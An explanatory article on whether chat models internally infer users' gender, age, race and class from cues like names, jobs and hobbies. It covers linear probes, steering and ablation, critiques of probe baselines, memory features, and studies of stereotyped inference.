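# Language models' internal inferences about user demographics, and whether answers should depend on them

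## How a chat model picks up who its user is, and how researchers look inside

A chat model is a language model that a company has trained to answer people's messages. A first name, a job, a hobby or a way of spelling in those messages is often enough to guess the writer's gender, age, education or socioeconomic status (SES, a person's position by income, wealth and class). Researchers report that they can read a model's guesses about these traits from the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Their findings have started a debate about whether the model's answers depend on those guesses, and whether they ever should.

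Suppose two school-leavers tell the same model that they finish school in June, have no idea what to do for work and would like some suggestions. One adds, "Quick please, I have dance class at five." The other sends the same message, but with wrestling practice instead of dance class. Neither mentions being a boy or a girl, but the model gives them different answers.

The two lists may differ only by chance, since chat models usually choose their words partly at random and can give one person different answers to the same message. The model may also have responded to the hobby itself, putting choreography on the dancer's list and coaching on the wrestler's. Or it may have used the hobby as a sign of gender, moving nursing up the dancer's list and engineering up the wrestler's. Even if the lists matched, one writer might get salaries and entry requirements while the other got encouragement.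 "The answer depends on the user" could describe most of these cases, though few people would object to a model suggesting choreography to a dancer.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, ran a similar experiment. They put a sport preference in the system prompt (text a chat product's operator places before the conversation), as though the product had remembered it from an earlier chat. They then asked for a choice between a stereotypically male occupation and a stereotypically female one. Recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted with the gender people associate with the sport.

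### Stated attributes, inferred attributes and cues

A stated attribute is one that the user, a profile or a system prompt gives explicitly, such as "I'm 67" or "I'm a woman". An inferred attribute is one that the model attributes to the user without being told. The model infers it from a cue, which is anything in the conversation that correlates with the attribute. Plenty of girls wrestle, so a model that guesses from wrestling that a user is male can be wrong even when the user has been truthful. Some phrases come close to stating an attribute. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti class "as a mother" as an implied attribute, but the gender is part of the word's meaning, whereas dance class only correlates with gender.

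How a model responds to a stated attribute is a poor guide to how it responds to a cue. Studies can blur the two because the simplest way to compare how a model treats men and women is to state the gender in the prompt. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's tests, GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context instead, but its advice still varied with the sport the user mentioned.

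A chat model can pick up cues about its user from wording, names, topics and earlier turns of the conversation. Wording includes vocabulary, dialect, spelling and, in some languages, the grammatical gender of the words people use about themselves. The user need not type a name, since ChatGPT may draw on the account name when the user has let it refer to past chats, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. A question about a pension or a school timetable is a cue to age, and the jobs, foods, cars and music that people mention all carry associations with gender, race or class. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had users disclose an attribute at the start of a conversation, the researchers could still read it from the model's internal numbers five or more turns later, with little loss.

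Stored memory can give a chat model information about its user from years of conversations instead of one. ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, kept short notes, mostly when the user gave a strong signal, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats without any such request. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, a much more capable version of this process went first to paying subscribers in the United States, with other countries and free accounts to follow within weeks. Free accounts had not had the background process before, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can now draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such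 as Gmail.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Anthropic also opened Claude's memory to free users in March 2026. Memory is now on by default for individual plans, while the owners of team and enterprise accounts decide for their members. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude saves sensitive topics only if users turn on a setting, and that it never saves criminal history, immigration status or government identification numbers. These rules for saved information do not affect what the model computes from a name or a hobby in the current conversation.

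OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with a user who asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the model returns a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's own camera, housing and strobes and recommends one compatible trigger. The user had told the model about this equipment and would presumably want it to use that information. But a list of specialist diving equipment also suggests something about the user's income, and the model still has that list whenever the user later asks about travel or money.

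Memory can also make a guess about a user look like something the user said. This can happen if a background process infers from months of chats that a user is a retired nurse, writes that down, and the product later passes the note to the model as text. ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and may see a list of sources beneath an answer, but OpenAI warns that the summary omits details and that the sources may not show every factor that shaped the response.

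### Tokens, layers and activations

Researchers look at a model's internal computation to find out whether it has formed a guess about the user that doesn't appear in its output. The model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. Each list has 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run and inspect, and 5,120 in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older model from Meta. The lists then pass through a series of layers, 24 in GPT-OSS 20B.

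Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into later ones. The other part, a small network known as an MLP, works on each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each reads it, computes something and adds the outcome to what is already there, so that for a layer ℓ

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + what attention adds + what the MLP adds.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer. In most studies of users, the term refers to the numbers in the residual stream at one chosen layer and token. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token to add to the answer, and repeats the process with the longer text.

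So in the two school-leavers' messages, attention can carry information from the word "dance" or "wrestling" to the last token, where the answer begins. The list at that token may therefore hold traces of the hobby, and perhaps of what the hobby suggests about the writer. Nobody has labelled the positions in the list, and there is no reason to expect one number out of 2,880 to stand for gender. A list of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that important concepts correspond to directions in that space.

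### Probes, steering and ablation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. Researchers collect conversations for which they know the user's attribute, record the activations, and fit a set of weights that separates one group from the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 messages in which users state their gender, race and class, and added someone else's attributes to each ("my neighbor is rich"), so that the probe had to tell the user from other people in the conversation. They then applied the same probes to messages that contained only a name or an occupation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained theirs on conversations that language models had role-played. Their formula is the standard one:

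p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

Here x is the list of activations and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts that sum into a number between 0 and 1, which the researcher reads as the probability that the user has the attribute.

The arithmetic is the same with two numbers per token as with 5,120, so a two-number model can serve as an example. Suppose training has given θ = (2, −1) for "the user is a woman". After the dance message the activations are (1.5, 0.5), so the inner product is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and p = σ(2.5), about 0.92. After the wrestling message they are (0.2, 1.4), so the inner product is 0.4 − 1.4 = −1, and p is about 0.27. Plotted on a graph, the points where p is one half form a straight line through the origin, perpendicular to θ.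 The probe classifies users as women if their activations fall on one side of this line and as men if they fall on the other.

The probability comes from the probe, not the model. A reading of 0.92 shows that a probe with the right weights can extract the attribute from the model's activations. The model may never perform that calculation, or may perform it without using the result.

Steering tests whether the direction affects what the model writes. During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, replacing x with x + N·v, where N sets the strength. In the toy model, take v to be θ itself and N to be 0.5. The wrestler's activations move from (0.2, 1.4) to (1.2, 0.9), and the probe's reading rises from 0.27 to about 0.82, although the message is the same. This rise follows from the arithmetic alone, so the text the model then writes is more informative.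 When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pushed activations along the gender direction and had models predict the user's first name, the predictions moved from men's names to women's in proportion to the strength of the push.

Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. The researcher measures how far the activations extend along v and subtracts that amount, leaving everything else unchanged. For the dancer in the toy model, this changes (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0), where the inner product with θ is zero and the probe outputs 0.5. The probe also outputs 0.5 for the wrestler after ablation. If the career suggestions then change, the model's normal answer depended on that direction. Steering alone cannot establish this, since a model may react to a strong push along a direction that plays no part in its normal answers. If the suggestions don't change after ablation, that may only mean that the model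 also carries the same information elsewhere.

### From Grundy to the dashboard

Computer systems adapted to a picture of their user decades before language models existed. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program Rich built to act as a librarian and recommend novels. Grundy asked for a name and a few words of self-description, then inferred the rest from stereotypes, Rich's term for clusters of traits that tend to go together. The name John alone activated the stereotype MAN, which led Grundy to assume that the reader liked fast plots, tolerated violence and had no taste for romance. Rich preferred inference to a questionnaire because a full set of questions would tire people, and because people often can't or won't describe themselves accurately.

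Grundy kept every guess in a readable record, with a value, a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000 and a justification. One sample record lists the gender as female with a confidence of 1,000, justified by the user's female name. The record also made mistakes traceable. A user named John described himself as Jewish, among other things, and Grundy inferred that he had liberal politics and an interest in religious questions. It recommended a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he declined, the program went through its reasons one at a time until it reached the wrong one, the interest in religion, and corrected the entry. Rich noticed that early guesses end up with more influence than later ones because they determine which questions come next, a weakness that persists in later systems.

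Later research on such programs mostly modeled other things about the user. By 1988, when Kobsa and Wahlster wrote their *Preface* to a journal issue on the subject, researchers took a user model to contain assumptions about a person's background knowledge, goals and plans. One system in that issue, Cécile Paris's TAILOR, described a device's parts to a reader who knew the domain and explained how the device worked to a beginner. In all of these systems, a designer decided what the program would record about its users and could read that record.

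Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) conjectured in *The System Model and the User Model* that chat models develop an internal model of their user during training, though nobody designed them to. Their example comes from Portuguese, in which a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT addressed one user in the masculine, even while helping her choose clothes for a formal event, and switched to the feminine once she mentioned a dress. They took this as a hint that the system's model of its user includes a gender feature, which had changed value, and guessed that the same happens in English, where it would not be visible. They conceded that the switch does not prove this, since a program that only reproduced the statistics of its training text would make it too.

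If such a user model exists, they argued, products should display it, much as a car displays its speed. A 53-year-old in London would then notice that the fashion advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland. They called the proposal tentative and untested, and warned that it might be unwise to show some features, such as gender, even if knowing them was useful. Chen and colleagues, including both of them, built a working version a year later. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) made the case again in *Dashboards for AI*.

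Rich could answer most questions about Grundy's picture of John by reading the file. Researchers have to run experiments to answer the same questions about a chat model's picture of the dancer and the wrestler, and a yes to one question does not answer the next.

1. Is the attribute encoded? Someone would have to read the writer's gender from the activations, and show that the probe had found more than the word "dance".
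2. Is it right? A model can encode a confident guess that merely repeats a stereotype about who dances.
3. Is it used? The career suggestions would have to change when a researcher alters or removes the direction and leaves the message alone.
4. Does it change the answers people get? Boys and girls who write in their own words would have to receive suggestions that differ in quality or content by enough to matter.
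5. Should it? No measurement settles this, and the answer may be different for a career than for a dose of medicine.

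## What it takes to show that a model encodes a user's attributes

Researchers who report that a model encodes its user's gender can mean three things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the next. The first is that gender is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. The second is that the model has computed it, so the activations contain information that the wording of the messages does not already reveal. The third is that the model represents it as a fact about the user, rather than about the topic or somebody the user has mentioned.

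A probe could tell the two school-leavers, the dancer and the wrestler, apart just by detecting the word "dance", but a text search would do that equally well. If the same probe also classified a user who mentioned ballet shoes as a girl, although no message in its training data contained ballet shoes, the model would have contributed an association between ballet and girls. But if the probe also classifies a boy as a girl when he writes, "Quick please, my sister has dance class at five", it is detecting the topic or the sister's gender rather than the user's.

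### Probing role-played users

Chen and colleagues wanted to probe LLaMa2Chat-13B for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but found no suitable collection of real conversations labelled with these attributes. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write conversations instead. Each prompt assigned the user an attribute and asked for a conversation to match, with instructions such as "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." This produced 13,900 conversations averaging 7.5 turns. Age had four classes (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), education had three (some schooling, high school, and college or beyond), socioeconomic status had three (lower, middle and upper) and gender had two. They dropped a non-binary class because of problems in the generated text and the probes, including a confusion of gender identity with sexual orientation.

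The prompts for age, education and socioeconomic status allowed the user to state the attribute. A role-played older adult could ask about arthritis or give her age as 71. The dataset mixes stated attributes with ones the model has to infer, so a high score on it does not show how well the model infers unstated attributes.

As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 guess each attribute from the text. Its guesses matched the assigned label in 88% of the age conversations, 93% of the gender conversations and 95% of the socioeconomic status conversations. It could not reach a firm answer on education unless the user had stated their education level.

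The probing went as follows:

1. The researchers gave LLaMa2Chat a conversation. After the user's last message, they began the model's reply with "I think the gender of this user is", or the same sentence with another attribute.
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of that sentence.
3. They trained one linear probe per class on 80% of the conversations, to separate that class from the others, and tested it on the remaining 20%.
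4. They repeated this at every layer and reported the accuracy of the best one.

These reading probes reached accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. The researchers also trained control probes for steering, using activations from the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. Those probes reached 0.91 to 0.96.

The added sentence prompts the model for the attribute, so a reading probe may detect a guess that the model makes only because it was prompted. Control probes come closer to an ordinary conversation, in which nobody has asked the model to guess the user's attributes.

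Accuracy generally rose with layer depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But the added sentence ends in the same word, "is", in every conversation. Before the first layer, the activations at that word are the same for every user, so no probe could beat chance there. Accuracy has to rise as attention brings in information from earlier tokens, even if that information is only a record of which words had appeared.

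### How far the words alone go

The obvious check is to train a classifier on the text of the same conversations, without using a language model. Its accuracy is the wording baseline. Garg (2026) trained such a classifier on counts of single words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters in *How High Is 0.6?*, an October preprint.

| Attribute | Guessing the most common class | Wording baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
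|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| SES | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the baseline's interval, and every control probe scores below the baseline's score. The baseline still reached 0.91 to 0.98 when Garg kept only the user's turns, so the role-played users' own messages revealed their attributes.

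They may have done so in ways that real people would not. On age, the word-count classifier reached 0.98, whereas GPT-4 agreed with the labels only 88% of the time and mostly confused neighbouring groups such as children and adolescents. The classifier was trained on the labels and GPT-4 was not. A classifier that beats GPT-4 at telling a role-played 12-year-old from a role-played 14-year-old has probably learned how GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write those roles.

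Garg tested this by training the word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and applying it to LLaMa2Chat's. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for SES, and Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the text. That explanation fits age and SES, where a classifier trained and tested only on LLaMa2Chat's conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, such a classifier reached 0.77, so switching generators lowered accuracy by only about one point, and the explanation fits poorly. LLaMa2Chat seems to have written men and women whose wording differed less to begin with.

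These lower baselines would leave more room for a probe to improve on them. But Chen and colleagues trained their probes on both generators' conversations together, so their results include no probe score to compare with these baselines.

### Headroom, worked through for gender

A probe score means little until one knows what the words alone would give and what the best possible method could achieve. Garg calls the gap between the two headroom, and measures how much of it a probe recovers:

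U = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the accuracy that a perfect reader of the whole conversation would reach. Garg cannot estimate it for Chen and colleagues' data and sets it to 1. For the gender reading probe, this gives

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

Garg reports 0.27, calculated from unrounded accuracies. At face value, this means the activations supply about a quarter of what the words do not. The control probe's score is −0.01 / 0.08, or about −0.13 (−0.09 from unrounded accuracies).

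Neither number is very reliable, because the denominator is so small. Dividing by 0.08 multiplies every error in the probe's accuracy by 12.5, compared with 2 if the baseline were chance, at 0.50. The baseline is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so U for the reading probe could be anywhere from 0.45 (0.05 / 0.11) down to zero. Chen and colleagues tested the gender probes on 480 conversations, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.92 is about ten conversations. For education, the control probe's U is −1.17, which can't be interpreted as a share. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison and treats these values of U as a sign that the headroom is small.

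The model may still encode the user's attributes when U is negative, because a control probe reads the activations at only one token, while the word classifier uses the entire conversation.

The prompts told the role-players to reveal their attribute, so Garg argues that high accuracy on these conversations shows neither that LLaMa2Chat has a user model nor that it lacks one. Garg writes that a proper test would need data in which the wording does not cue the attribute. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a chat model can infer the attribute only from the text. A workable version would test the probe on cues that a word classifier could not have learned from the probe's training data.

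Garg's analysis of different probes shows how well this can work. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. In one test, they trained the probes on statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested them on statements about translations between Spanish and English. A word classifier trained on the same number comparisons scored 0.49 on the translations, which is chance, while the probes scored 0.97. Knowing how false number comparisons are worded does not help identify a wrong translation, so the difference in scores must come from information in the model.

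The objection also doesn't apply to one of Chen and colleagues' own results. Besides probing, they gave LLaMa2Chat the possible answers and had it complete the sentence about the user. It named the assigned class in 86% of the gender conversations, 77% for SES, 60% for age and 45% for education. Nobody had trained it on the labels, so it could not have learned the dataset's quirks from them. LLaMa2Chat can evidently infer a good deal about a role-played user when prompted, though some of these users had stated the answer. When the researchers asked it directly about the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations.

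*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the same approach further. In one example, a user talks about going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the researchers start the model's reply as a Wikipedia infobox with a blank for gender. They then trace the model's answer back through its individual neurons, which shows how the model makes the inference in more detail than a probe can. But the blank prompts the model to state a gender, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would have made the inference while answering a question about protein powder.

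### Training on disclosures, testing on names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on stated attributes and then tested them on cues. This is the best available reply to Garg, although their paper came out ten months earlier. They used four models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. A quarter of the training messages were translations into ten other languages. Another 500 messages, mostly factual questions and programming tasks, disclosed nothing about the user. The probes read the last token of the message, and no sentence was added to ask about the user.

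Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report their results as AUCs. For gender, the AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for "woman" than it gives a randomly chosen man. A probe that is no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. On stated attributes, the AUC was at least 0.99 in the three larger models and 0.921 in OLMo.

The name test used the 50 most common first names for each sex from US Census records, and the 50 most common last names for Black and for White people. Each name appeared in 25 short messages, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". In Magistral, the probes separated men's first names from women's with an AUC of 0.989, and Black people's last names from White people's with an AUC of 0.984. The other three models showed the same pattern.

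A name mentioned only in passing may be encoded much more weakly. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, for prompts in which a man's or woman's name appeared only as the sign-off. Accuracy peaked at 0.717 in the fifth layer and stayed between 0.61 and 0.68 in most others. These probes averaged the activations over the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal from a single word at the end, and accuracy is a different measure from AUC. Still, a message that is little more than an introduction is about the easiest case for a probe.

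For occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had users mention one of 50 jobs. They compared the probes' readings with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for each job's share of women and hourly wage. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the probe and the statistics rank the jobs in the same order.

| Model | AUC on stated attributes | Gender reading and share of women | Class reading and hourly wage |
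|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.921 | plotted without a coefficient | plotted without a coefficient |

The gender readings closely track the gender makeup of the workforce. The class readings track wages much less closely in two of the three models with a reported coefficient, even though the class probes did about as well as the gender probes when users stated these attributes. A probe that can read class from "I'm poor" may therefore not be able to read income from a job.

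The probes also worked on possessions and tastes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used an earlier survey in which 398 people in the United States had rated 59 items, including foods, vehicles and kinds of music, by gender, race and class. They took pairs of items that the respondents had rated clearly differently. GPT-OSS put 80.3% of these pairs in the same order as the respondents for gender and race, and 68.3% for class, where guessing would give 50%. Results for class again varied most, with 88.9% for vehicles but only 51.2% for clothes.

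These results largely answer Garg's objection. A word classifier trained on "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" cannot learn that nannies are mostly women and plumbers mostly men, so the link between job and gender has to come from the model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not run such a classifier, and Garg's analysis does not cover their data. But it would be surprising if word counts from the disclosures came close to a correlation of 0.8 with the share of women in a job.

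OLMo probably learned to associate jobs and sports with gender from its training text. That text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 10 billion tokens of it and collected a thousand passages for each job and sport. GPT-5 then labelled the gender of the person doing the job or sport in each passage. The share of women in these passages correlated with the gender the probe predicted from OLMo's activations, at 0.795 across jobs and 0.776 across sports. The researchers do not claim that these correlations show the passages caused the associations.

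Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes show that the models contribute something beyond the wording of the disclosures, but transfer doesn't establish that the models have drawn a conclusion about the user. A probe that predicts "woman" after "I work as a nanny" may be detecting the job's association with women. If the word "nanny" mostly appears near women in the training text, the model's activations for that word may carry a trace of gender no matter who is speaking. Earlier researchers found similar associations between jobs and genders in word embeddings, a much simpler technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and involves no conversation or user.

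### The user, the topic or somebody else

The training messages mention other people, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes learn to distinguish the user's attributes from theirs. The probes still worked on harder examples, such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy", and on messages where a pregnant user describes a poor Black man giving up his seat for her.

This is fairly good evidence for stated attributes, though a classifier that counts word pairs might also get many of the simpler messages right, because "I'm poor" and "is rich" are different pairs. The evidence is weaker for cues, because the published examples of the name and job messages mention nobody else whose gender could be confused with the user's. One can argue that training with neighbours produced a direction specific to the user, and that names and jobs then activated that direction. A more direct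 test would compare "I work as a nanny" with "my sister works as a nanny". If the gender reading were strong after the first message and weak after the second, the association would be specific to the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not report this comparison.

A probe may miss a trait that a model encodes. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with four sentences implying one of 15 traits, such as patient or athletic. They found that the activations at one token can carry the traits of two characters at once. One set of directions represents the current character and a nearly unrelated set represents the previous one. The label "patient" can thus correspond to at least two directions, and a probe trained only on current characters may miss the trait in previous ones, or vice versa.

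The researchers then had the user and the model each describe themselves in one turn, in the style "Me: I find myself drawn to jigsaw puzzles". The same directions represented the traits in these descriptions as in those of invented characters, with about the same accuracy. The two should have differed if chat models kept facts about the user in a separate place. Bogdan and Lindsey also found no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B or in a larger Qwen model.

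The experiment is a limited test of user models because its prompt introduced the exchange as a game in which players could describe either themselves or a made-up character, and because it tested personality traits rather than demographics. A model can also keep track of who said what about whom without a separate place for the user. But the result does weaken the idea that a user model is a distinct record inside the network, like the one Grundy kept.

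It also offers another explanation for why Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could still read an attribute five or more turns after the user had disclosed it. The model may keep facts about its user readily available, but if the user disclosed the attribute in the opening message, it may have stayed readable because it came first. In Bogdan and Lindsey's lists, traits generally became hard to read once the text had moved on by two or more characters, but the first character's traits remained readable deep into the list.

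### Conversations that people wrote themselves

Real users aren't instructed to reveal their gender when they write. Chen and colleagues tested their probes once on text by real people, using comments from 3,044 Reddit users whose gender earlier researchers had labelled from the tags beside their usernames. They gave LLaMa2Chat five comments from each user. The gender reading probe, still trained only on role-played conversations, scored 0.85, averaged over men and women so that the larger group didn't dominate, while the control probe scored 0.70.

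This kind of transfer could answer Garg's objection, because the writing habits of GPT-3.5 are of little use on Reddit. The only thing missing is a comparison with a word classifier trained on the role-plays, which would also pick up phrases such as "my husband" that indicate the same gender in a role-play and in a real comment. Garg ran no such classifier on the Reddit comments. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap between 0.85 and 0.70 arose because the control probes were not trained on this kind of request. The model may also carry less information about gender to the end of a message when no sentence prompts it to.

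In their dashboard study, which had 19 participants, the displayed guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, 11 were women and 17 were between 18 and 34. A display that always showed "adult, college, female" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming that the two participants outside that age range were under 65.

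Probes score much lower on larger collections of real conversations than on the role-plays. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 English conversations from users who had reported their own demographics. It trained probes on the last token in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights all groups equally, so always naming the largest group scores poorly. The best probes scored around 40 when choosing among all the groups and around 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 50. In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always naming the largest group, except Gemma's probe for education on one of the two collections.

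Asking a model directly worked no better. Neplenbroek and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, guess seven attributes of each author in one of the collections. On five of the seven, it did no better than always naming the most common group. The exceptions were gender and English proficiency. It tended to default to "male", "native speaker" and "18–34 years old".

Low scores on real conversations may be due to a lack of clues in the text as much as to the models. In most of the larger collection, participants started from a prompt that the organisers had written, such as a request for cafés in an Indian city. If a message holds few clues to its author's education, no reader could infer it well, and the ceiling in Garg's formula is far below 1. Garg demonstrates this with a small model trained to combine the results of several studies, a task whose ceiling can be calculated exactly.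 When the data became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe therefore recovered about the same share of the headroom as before, 0.82 compared with 0.78. The ceiling for real chat users is unknown, so a score of 70 could mean that the model infers little or that it infers nearly everything the text allows.

Neplenbroek and colleagues compared their probes with guessing, not with a classifier trained on the words, so even the modest gains they found may come from the topic. In one of their collections, younger people were more likely to discuss looking for a job. A probe could therefore predict age better than chance by detecting that a conversation is about job applications, even if the model doesn't encode the user's age.

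## Correct inference and stereotype: what the model's guesses rest on

A model that links job applications with youth, or nannying with women, will often guess right. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's tests, the gender readings for occupations roughly followed the actual share of women in each job. But the guess is based on who else does the job, so a male nanny gets the same guess as his female colleagues.

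*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) defines stereotypes as overgeneralizations of a person's characteristics based on their demographic group. For example, someone might assume that a pupil likes dancing because she is a girl. A chat model guessing about its user goes in the other direction, inferring from the user's interest in dancing that the user is a girl. A stereotyped inference therefore assigns a user to a group only because people associate the cue with that group.

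Such an inference can be accurate on average. Suppose a school has as many girls as boys, and 20% of the girls and 5% of the boys take dance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pupil who mentions dance class is a girl is

P(girl | dance) = (0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.80.

Only one in five girls at this school dances, so "girls dance" describes them poorly. But 80% of the dancers are girls, so a model that always guesses that a dancer is a girl is right 80% of the time. All of its errors are about boys, because it mistakes every boy who dances for a girl.

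A model can also guess worse than the statistics allow. It may treat an 80% guess as certain, or rely on an association that doesn't hold among the people who use it. It may also count one fact several times. A pupil who mentions dance class, ballet shoes and a recital has mostly revealed that they do ballet. If a model treats these as three independent cues, each favouring "girl" by 4 to 1, it will reach odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%.

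### Conversations about miso soup and beer

To see how far models rely on stereotypes, researchers need conversations in which they control every cue. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues' role-plays don't allow this, because the model that wrote them often conveyed a user's attributes through stereotypes. The model Chen and colleagues studied is not the only one with internal representations of users. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports directions for gender, age, education and SES in several chatbots with publicly available weights.

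Neplenbroek and colleagues wrote the user's messages from templates and had three models reply: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The user gives an introduction, then asks for advice in six more rounds. Each round mentions a food, drink, hobby or character trait, as in "I often eat miso soup, it's my favorite food." The 404 stereotyped items include miso soup (Asian), beer (male), going to the mall (teenage) and "me being lazy" (low SES), and the six neutral items include bread, water and watching movies.

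The study covers 13 groups: four ages (child, teenager, adult, older adult), three genders (female, male, non-binary), four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White) and two levels of socioeconomic status. The researchers found no stereotyped items for non-binary people, so this group appears only in the introductions. The study uses four types of conversation, with 250 conversations for each group or pair of groups.

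| Introduction | Topics in the next six rounds | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| States no attribute | Neutral | "Hello", then bread | 250 |
| States no attribute | Stereotyped | "Hello", then miso soup | 3,000 |
| States an attribute | Neutral | "Hi, I'm a woman", then bread | 3,250 |
| States an attribute | Stereotyped for a different group | "Hi, I'm a woman", then beer | 7,500 |

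The researchers trained their probes only on introductions, each followed by Chen and colleagues' sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", or its equivalent for another attribute. Introductions like "Hello" had their own class, "no information", so the probes did not have to assign every user to a demographic group. The researchers then inserted the same sentence at several points in each conversation, read the probes in the last five layers, and removed the sentence. Since the probes' training data included no foods or hobbies, any link between miso soup and Asian people had to come from the model.

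The next table covers users who said nothing about themselves. It shows the percentage of probe predictions that named each group after six rounds, first with neutral topics and then with topics stereotyped for that group.

| Group | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0 → 24.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Black | 28.1 → 87.0 | 0 → 13.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Hispanic | 0 → 89.0 | 0 → 53.8 | 0 → 5.4 |
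| White | 7.9 → 26.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Female | 35.6 → 92.6 | 0.1 → 20.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Male | 60.6 → 71.9 | 0.3 → 10.9 | 1.5 → 10.5 |
| High SES | 19.3 → 66.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Low SES | 77.0 → 85.8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Stereotyped topics moved Gemma's readings a great deal, Llama's less and OLMo's hardly at all. But Gemma's readings were already strange with neutral topics. After six rounds on topics such as bread, water and movies, the age probe classified every user as a child, and the SES probe classified 77% as low. The rise from 7.4% to 98.8% in users classified as Asian is much too large to be drift of this kind, but the 85.8% classified as low SES after stereotyped topics is not far above the 77% after neutral ones.

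Neplenbroek and colleagues also checked which group's name the model rated most likely to complete the inserted sentence. By this measure, OLMo did respond to stereotypes. A word for "female" came first in 74.4% of conversations on female-stereotyped topics, compared with 16.4% on neutral ones. The measure can't return "no information", so some group always comes first. For Llama, "female" came first in every neutral conversation, although the probe almost never predicted it. With both methods, stereotyped topics affect all three models, but the results often differ on which groups show the effect and how large it is.

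As with the nanny, part of the rise may reflect the topic rather than the user, because "Asian" can describe miso soup as well as a person. The study also cannot separate accurate associations from false ones, because the researchers took the foods, drinks and hobbies from 141 social science articles and kept items reported either as stereotypes or as a group's actual preferences.

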